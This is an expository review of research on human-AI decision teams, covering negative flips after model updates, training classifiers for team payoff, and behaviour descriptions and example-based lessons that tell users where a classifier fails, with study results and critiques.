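
Recent work usually calls a new error a negative flip. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), the negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that become wrong in the new version, which equals 1 minus compatibility. The paper tests whether signals available when a language model answers can predict which answers will flip, and concludes that no signal does so universally. So developers may know how many correct answers an update will make wrong but be unable to tell users which ones.

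*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that negative flips in image classifiers are most likely when developers add categories. The extra categories shrink the margin by which the correct category outscores the others, so a small shift can change even a confident answer. Training that preserves the old margins reduces the flips, but the classifier may learn the new categories less well.

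Another option is to keep the old answers and only let the system withhold some of them. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) does this, and sets the threshold for abstaining by checking how many originally correct answers the system would lose. After the update, a user might miss a useful answer but would not see a new wrong one.

An update can change a classifier's explanations without changing its answers. *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (2026) extends compatibility to the explanations that decision trees provide. A loan officer who trusts a classifier because it uses past repayments might reasonably reconsider if the new version based the same answers on postcodes.

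### Relearning after an update

The case for compatibility is weaker if users can quickly learn how the new version behaves. In the example of 100 cases, the team eventually gets 97 right with either update. If the user needed 100 cases to relearn after the incompatible update, the team would make 8 fewer right decisions in that time than with the old version. It would then need about 270 more cases to make up the loss. That may be acceptable for a spam filter, but not for a classifier that detects a rare cancer.

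Users may not notice that they need to relearn anything. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research showing that users often keep trusting a system after an update makes it worse. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, adds that even experts may be unable to tell why the new version gives a different answer to the same input, a problem he calls update opacity. A doctor who sees the answer change can't tell whether the new one is better, and may assume the latest version is right. A doctor who works at two hospitals could face the same problem on a single day if each hospital retrains its own copy of the classifier.

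Hatherley also raises two objections to compatibility as a remedy. First, in some tasks nobody can calculate it reliably, because experts disagree about the right answers. Sepsis, for example, has no universally agreed definition or test. Second, compatibility can reduce the benefit of an update meant to correct a decline in performance. The penalty for new errors gives less relative weight to the cases that the old version now gets wrong, which are the reason for the update. However, if the developers use up-to-date labels, the penalty doesn't reward the classifier for repeating answers that have become wrong.

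### Training for the team's payoff

New errors do the most harm where users follow the classifier. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, apply the same reasoning to a classifier's initial training. They argue that developers should maximise the team's payoff, even if the classifier becomes less accurate.

In their model, a right decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses β. The user can accept the classifier's answer or solve the case alone, which costs λ in time and effort. The user is right with probability a on every case they solve, and takes the classifier's confidence at face value. Such a user accepts an answer if its confidence is at least

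c = a − λ/(1 + β)

If p is the probability that the classifier gives to the true label, the expected payoff on a case is

- (1 + β)p − β, if the user accepts the answer;
- (1 + β)a − β − λ, if the user solves the case.

Training maximises the average of this quantity in place of the usual measure of fit.

In the main experiments, the user was always right (a = 1), β was 1 and λ was 0.5, so the threshold is 75% and solving a case earns 0.5. Suppose one classifier is right 74% of the time and reports 74% confidence in every answer. The user solves every case and earns 0.5 on each. A second classifier is right 95% of the time on half the cases and 50% of the time on the rest, and reports those figures as its confidence. It is less accurate overall, at 72.5%, but the user can accept its confident answers, earning 0.9 on average, and solve the other cases. The average payoff across all cases rises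 to 0.7.

The results on real data were less favourable. The table compares ordinary training with payoff training for linear classifiers. The realised payoff depends on whether each final decision was right.

| Data | Accuracy | Expected payoff | Realised payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit risk | 72.9% → 48.2% | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| German credit | 75.4% → 73.9% | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
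| Reoffending | 66.9% → 49.9% | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
| Death in hospital | 88.1% → 87.7% | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |

Expected payoff rose on three of the four datasets, but realised payoff fell on all four, and did so again when the researchers used neural networks. On the FICO data, the classifier learned to be uncertain about every case, so the user solved them all and earned 0.5, even though the classifier's advice had been useful before this training.

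Bansal and colleagues attribute the gap to a general mismatch between what training optimises and how researchers judge the result. There may be a more specific reason in the formula. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of a group of cases and reports 90% confidence. A user who accepts its answers earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. But the formula gives 0.8 for each right answer and −0.8 for each wrong one, which averages 0.64. If the classifier reported 100% confidence in the same answers, the formula would give an average of 0.8. The expected payoff can therefore rise because the classifier has become overconfident, even if the user's decisions stay the same.

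The researchers also simplified each real dataset to two features so that they could search exhaustively for the best linear classifier. Searching for the highest realised payoff raised it by 0.005 for death in hospital and 0.007 for reoffending, but lowered it slightly on the two credit datasets. On an artificial dataset that they designed to illustrate the idea, payoff training raised the realised payoff from 0.593 to 0.654, while accuracy fell by 16.5 points. The most accurate classifier therefore need not give the highest payoff, but these experiments give little evidence that the difference matters on real data.

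### A test with real users

Those experiments involved no people, and they assumed a user who is equally accurate on every case, which is unrealistic. Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024) instead assume in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance* that people follow advice when their confidence in their own judgement is below some threshold. The classifier's accuracy then matters most on cases where people are unsure. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best training weight for each case is 1 minus the person's confidence.

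The researchers tested this with 130 people who identified photographs of five everyday objects and five dog breeds. They estimated how confident people would be about each photograph by measuring how often people in a pilot study agreed on its label.

| Photographs | Standard AI alone | Weighted AI alone | People with standard AI | People with weighted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
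| Dogs | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| All | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

The weighted classifier was less accurate, but the human-AI team performed better with it. It helped people with the dogs, and they seem to have ignored its poor advice about objects, which they could recognise themselves. This is much better evidence than the payoff experiments provide, because real people made the decisions.

The practical benefit is less certain. Someone who always followed the standard classifier would have scored 73%, only two points below the best team. Mahmood and colleagues stopped training early, when the classifiers were about as accurate as people, because a fully trained one would have left little for people to add. A developer would probably do better to finish training the standard classifier, if that were possible.

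In simulations, training with weights based on the wrong distribution of users' thresholds usually still improved on standard training. The main exception was when users' thresholds tended to be either very high or very low.

### Agreeing with users to keep their trust

If a classifier is poor on easy cases, people who see it contradict judgements they feel sure of may also stop following it on hard ones. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) adds this to the model of the user. If the classifier disagrees with a user on 30% of the cases where the user is confident, the user follows it on only 70% of the others. Suppose that on those other cases the classifier is right 80% of the time and the user 50%. The team will be right on 71% of them. If the disagreements fell to 10%, it would be right on 77%.

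Amin and colleagues therefore train two classifiers, one to agree with people where they are confident and the other to be right where they are unsure. For each case, the system shows the answer of whichever classifier is more confident. They tested it on the same kinds of photograph that Mahmood and colleagues used, with simulated users who were right 65.1% of the time without help.

| System | AI alone | Simulated team |
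|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| One classifier trained for team accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two classifiers | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The pair gave the best team result, but it was far more accurate than the standard classifier, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from fitting it to the user. Anyone who always followed the pair's advice would have done better than the simulated team. The simulated users also behaved exactly as the designers assumed, so the test can't show what would happen if real users lost trust for other reasons.

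The system can also earn unwarranted trust. By Jacovi and colleagues' definition, trust is warranted only if the classifier's trustworthiness caused it. Here one classifier learns to repeat people's confident judgements, including the wrong ones. A loan officer who was confidently wrong about self-employed applicants would see the system agree and would trust it more. This agreement does no harm in Amin and colleagues' model, because confident users there never change their minds, but a real officer might have done so if the system had disagreed.

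## Telling users where a classifier fails

Developers can also leave a classifier as it is and correct what users believe about it. The bank could add a note to the loan officer's screen that the classifier is right on only 50% of self-employed applicants. An officer who had always followed the classifier could then go from 240 right decisions in 300 to 260. If the officer had to learn this from experience alone, the bank would make some bad loans in the meantime.

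### Behaviour descriptions

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, use the term "behaviour descriptions" for notes that tell users where a system fails. To write one, a developer finds a subgroup of inputs on which the system does unusually badly, measures its accuracy there on labelled cases, and states the result in plain words. For example, a developer might tell users that a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues recommend simple descriptions that help users decide what to do, and advise describing only common or serious failures because people start to ignore warnings they see all the time.

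They tested the idea on 225 online workers in the United States, who each classified 30 items in one of three tasks. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw the answers plus a description for each item in a weak subgroup. The AI was simulated and was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five items in one weak subgroup and one of five in another. Its overall accuracy was 73%, but the researchers told participants it was 90%.

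| Task | Subgroup with 40% accuracy | Subgroup with 20% accuracy | Gain over working alone, with AI and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Under 50 words | More than three exclamation marks | About 14 points |
| Labelling satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses | Not significant |
| Identifying birds | Two kinds of wren | Two kinds of woodpecker | About 8 points |

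These gains combine the effects of the AI and the descriptions. Cabrera and colleagues found that adding descriptions to the AI's answers did not significantly raise overall accuracy on any task.

The descriptions helped most clearly in the woodpecker task. People working alone could usually tell the two kinds apart, but those who saw the AI's answers without descriptions often accepted its mistakes. Descriptions largely prevented this. The woodpecker task was also the only one where people with descriptions did better than both unaided people and the AI. In the satellite task, people were right about 90% of the time on their own and corrected the AI's mistakes without a warning.

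Descriptions did not improve accuracy on the subgroups of hotel reviews where the AI was weak. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants knew the AI was probably wrong but not whether to override it. But each review is either genuine or fake, so when the AI is right only 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. A participant who reversed the AI's answers in both subgroups and followed it elsewhere would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right. Always following the AI would have got 22 right, and the average participant with descriptions got fewer than that. Telling participants to choose the opposite answer might have been more useful than giving them an accuracy figure.

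Cabrera and colleagues also think descriptions made people rely more on the AI for ordinary items, because its errors seemed confined to a few known groups. Accuracy on ordinary hotel reviews was about 7 points higher with descriptions than with the AI's answers alone, but they do not report this difference as significant. Participants' ratings of how much they trusted the AI, how helpful it was and whether they would use it again did not differ significantly.

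### Teaching by selected examples

Users may also be able to work out a rule from well-chosen cases. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, assume that people apply the lesson of one case to others that resemble it closely enough, and otherwise follow their existing habits. The method treats the cases within that limit of similarity as a region, and selects examples in four steps:

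1. For each past case with a known answer, estimate whether the person or the classifier is more likely to be right. This determines whether the person should defer to the classifier.
2. For each case and each possible size of region around it, predict how well the team would do if the person learned that lesson.
3. Discard regions where too few of the cases call for the same decision.
4. Add the case and region that would improve the team's results most, then repeat from step 2 until there are enough examples.

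If every case in each region calls for the same decision, this procedure achieves at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the improvement that the best set of the same size would bring. The guarantee holds only for people who generalise as the model assumes.

The learner answers each selected question, then sees the correct answer, the classifier's answer and the recommended decision. The learner is then shown two more cases, one just inside the region and one just outside it, along with words that describe the region, and finally writes a rule. For example, a loan officer might study a self-employed designer whom the classifier misclassified, compare her with a salaried designer whom it classified correctly, and write "don't follow it on the self-employed".

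Mozannar and colleagues tested this on 150 online workers who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. One group of 50 studied nine selected examples, and another 50 had no teaching. During the test, the taught group had to decide, without seeing the AI's answer, whether to use it, while the untaught group could see it first. The scores measure how closely the words of the final answers matched the correct ones, with 100 for a perfect match.

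| Group | Overall | When using the AI's answer | When answering themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untaught | 57.6 | 57.8 | 57.6 |
| Taught | 58.2 | 50.7 | 67.6 |
| Taught, wrote accurate rules (25 people) | 62.8 | 53.4 | 73.9 |
| Taught, wrote inaccurate rules (25 people) | 53.5 | 50.0 | 60.6 |

The taught group had less information than the untaught group but did as well. Teaching helped people recognise when to answer for themselves, but not when to use the AI. In a third group, which studied examples chosen by a different method, only 14 of the 50 people wrote accurate rules.

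People who wrote accurate rules scored about 9 points higher than those who didn't, but they may simply have been more careful workers. Even so, they often failed to follow their own rules. If they had used the AI only on its good topics, they would have scored close to 100 when using it, not 53.4.

### Finding the failures

Both experiments used simulated systems whose weaknesses the researchers had chosen. In practice, someone has to find the weaknesses first. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated this search in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their software finds groups of similar cases where people tend to rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model describes each group, then revises the description after seeing cases that it wrongly includes or leaves out. In one example, the model first described a group of road photographs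 as highways at night. After the software supplied more photographs, including one of a busy city street, the model changed the description to clear and uncongested highways at night.

They used the method to teach people to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs with help from a real image-recognition system. People who had lessons were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for those who used the system without lessons and 79.0% for the system alone. The lessons made no difference when people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. Accuracy was 74.4% with lessons and 75.0% without. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations already showed people when it was unsure.

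Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons had failed for language models. They use two measures to decide whether a group of cases is worth teaching:

coverage = (errors in the group) / (all errors)

error ratio = (errors in the group) / (right answers in the group)

The bank's self-employed applicants are an ideal group to teach users about. They account for 50 of the classifier's 60 errors, a coverage of 83%, and their error ratio is 50/50 = 1. The error ratio for salaried applicants is 10/190, or about 0.05.

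Other systems' errors are harder to describe with a short rule. Stringham and colleagues sorted school mathematics problems by the skill each one tests and looked for skills with an error ratio of at least 0.5. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which covered 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but a more accurate system may have fewer failures that a short rule can describe.

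The researchers then tested whether automatic methods could find and describe these groups. A language model scored each description from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Descriptions from the software used in the traffic-light study never averaged more than 3.25, a level at which they often left out important details. Giving a language model all the errors and asking what they had in common worked better in most cases, with a best average of 4.47. Developers can therefore automate part of the search, but they should check the descriptions before showing them to users. No method can find a failure that is missing from the data. If the bank's records contained no seasonal workers, for instance, nobody could use them to warn officers about that group.

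### How many rules people can use

Stringham and colleagues argue that users cannot remember all the patterns when errors are scattered across many small groups. Designers can reduce how much users must remember by showing each description beside the cases it applies to, as Cabrera and colleagues did. However, reminders did not help in the experiments by Mozannar, Lee and colleagues. In the traffic-light task, people given both lessons and reminders were right 79.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for those given only lessons. On the multiple-choice questions, people given only reminders were right 69.8% of the time, compared with 75.0% for those given neither. This difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but the reminders added about six seconds per question.

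Users must also recognise which cases a rule covers. Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, to predict when GPT-3.5 would fail on multiple-choice questions, before and after they studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses. Predictions improved for 18 of the 20. Participants saw the same questions both times and the study had no comparison group, so practice may explain some of the gain.

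Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Participants seem to have applied descriptions to the wrong questions. More rules would give users more chances to make this mistake.

Stringham and colleagues prefer to measure such predictions rather than the accuracy of the person and AI together, because users may recognise a likely failure but be unable to answer the question themselves. Predictions are a better test of what people have learned, but the bank cares about decisions. The note about self-employed applicants improves those decisions only because the officer is right on 70% of these applicants, and an officer who was right on 50% would gain nothing from it.

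### Warnings and general distrust

A warning about one group may make users doubt the classifier on every group. With the note on screen, the officer makes 20 more correct decisions among the 100 self-employed applicants. But overriding the classifier on a salaried applicant lowers the chance of a correct decision from 95% to 70%, so doing this for 80 of the 200 salaried applicants would cancel the gain.

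He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, found some evidence of such an effect. They had 234 people judge two sets of ten hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right about eight in each set. Between the sets, most participants looked for mistakes in the AI's answers and explanations for eight other reviews, then received feedback. When participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time before this exercise and 28% afterwards. Their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, but their trust ratings did not change significantly.

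The AI was wrong on half of the reviews in the exercise but only a fifth of the others, so participants had some reason to lower their opinion of it. It is also unclear whether the exercise caused the change, because changes in reliance did not differ significantly between these participants and a comparison group that judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

In the traffic-light study, by contrast, people who received the lessons chose the AI's answer more often, 25.5% of the time compared with 16.5% for those who didn't. Those lessons covered where to use the AI as well as where to ignore it, whereas He and colleagues' exercise showed mistakes without identifying a kind of review on which the AI was weak. This may explain the different results, although no experiment has compared the two kinds of warning directly. It would be sensible for the bank to add to the note that the classifier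 is right on 95% of salaried applicants.

### Disclosing limitations to lay users

Disclosing a limitation may even raise trust. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, studied 418 people in the United Kingdom and a classifier that distinguishes melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Participants first read one of five introductions:

- no example predictions;
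- two examples where the classifier was confident;
- two where it was unconfident;
- one of each;
- one of each, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can greatly change the prediction.

Each participant then saw 15 predictions, each with scores for how likely melanoma was and how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that influenced it. They rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy. The researchers paid a bonus for the best estimates.

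People who saw the demonstration rated their trust about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who saw no examples, and their accuracy estimates were also about 6 points higher. On a general questionnaire about trust in the system, the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences between participants, such as their general tendency to trust AI.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that disclosing a classifier's limitations can affect how well trust matches its performance, but their evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. People who saw the demonstration did not give significantly different ratings from people who saw the same kinds of example without it, which is the fairest comparison. Whether the higher ratings were better calibrated depended on how the researchers measured the classifier's performance. Which 15 cases people saw explained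 much more of the variation in calibration than the introduction did, and trust did not become better calibrated as people saw more cases.

The experiment measured only ratings. Participants did not have to decide whether to follow the classifier, so the results cannot show whether the disclosure changed their reliance on it. The three ratings for each case were also so closely correlated (0.87 to 0.93) that participants may not have distinguished trust from expected accuracy.

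The demonstration showed people that the classifier was fragile, but not which of the 15 predictions to doubt. A behaviour description would be more specific. For example, it might give the classifier's accuracy on blurred photographs and appear beside each blurred photograph.
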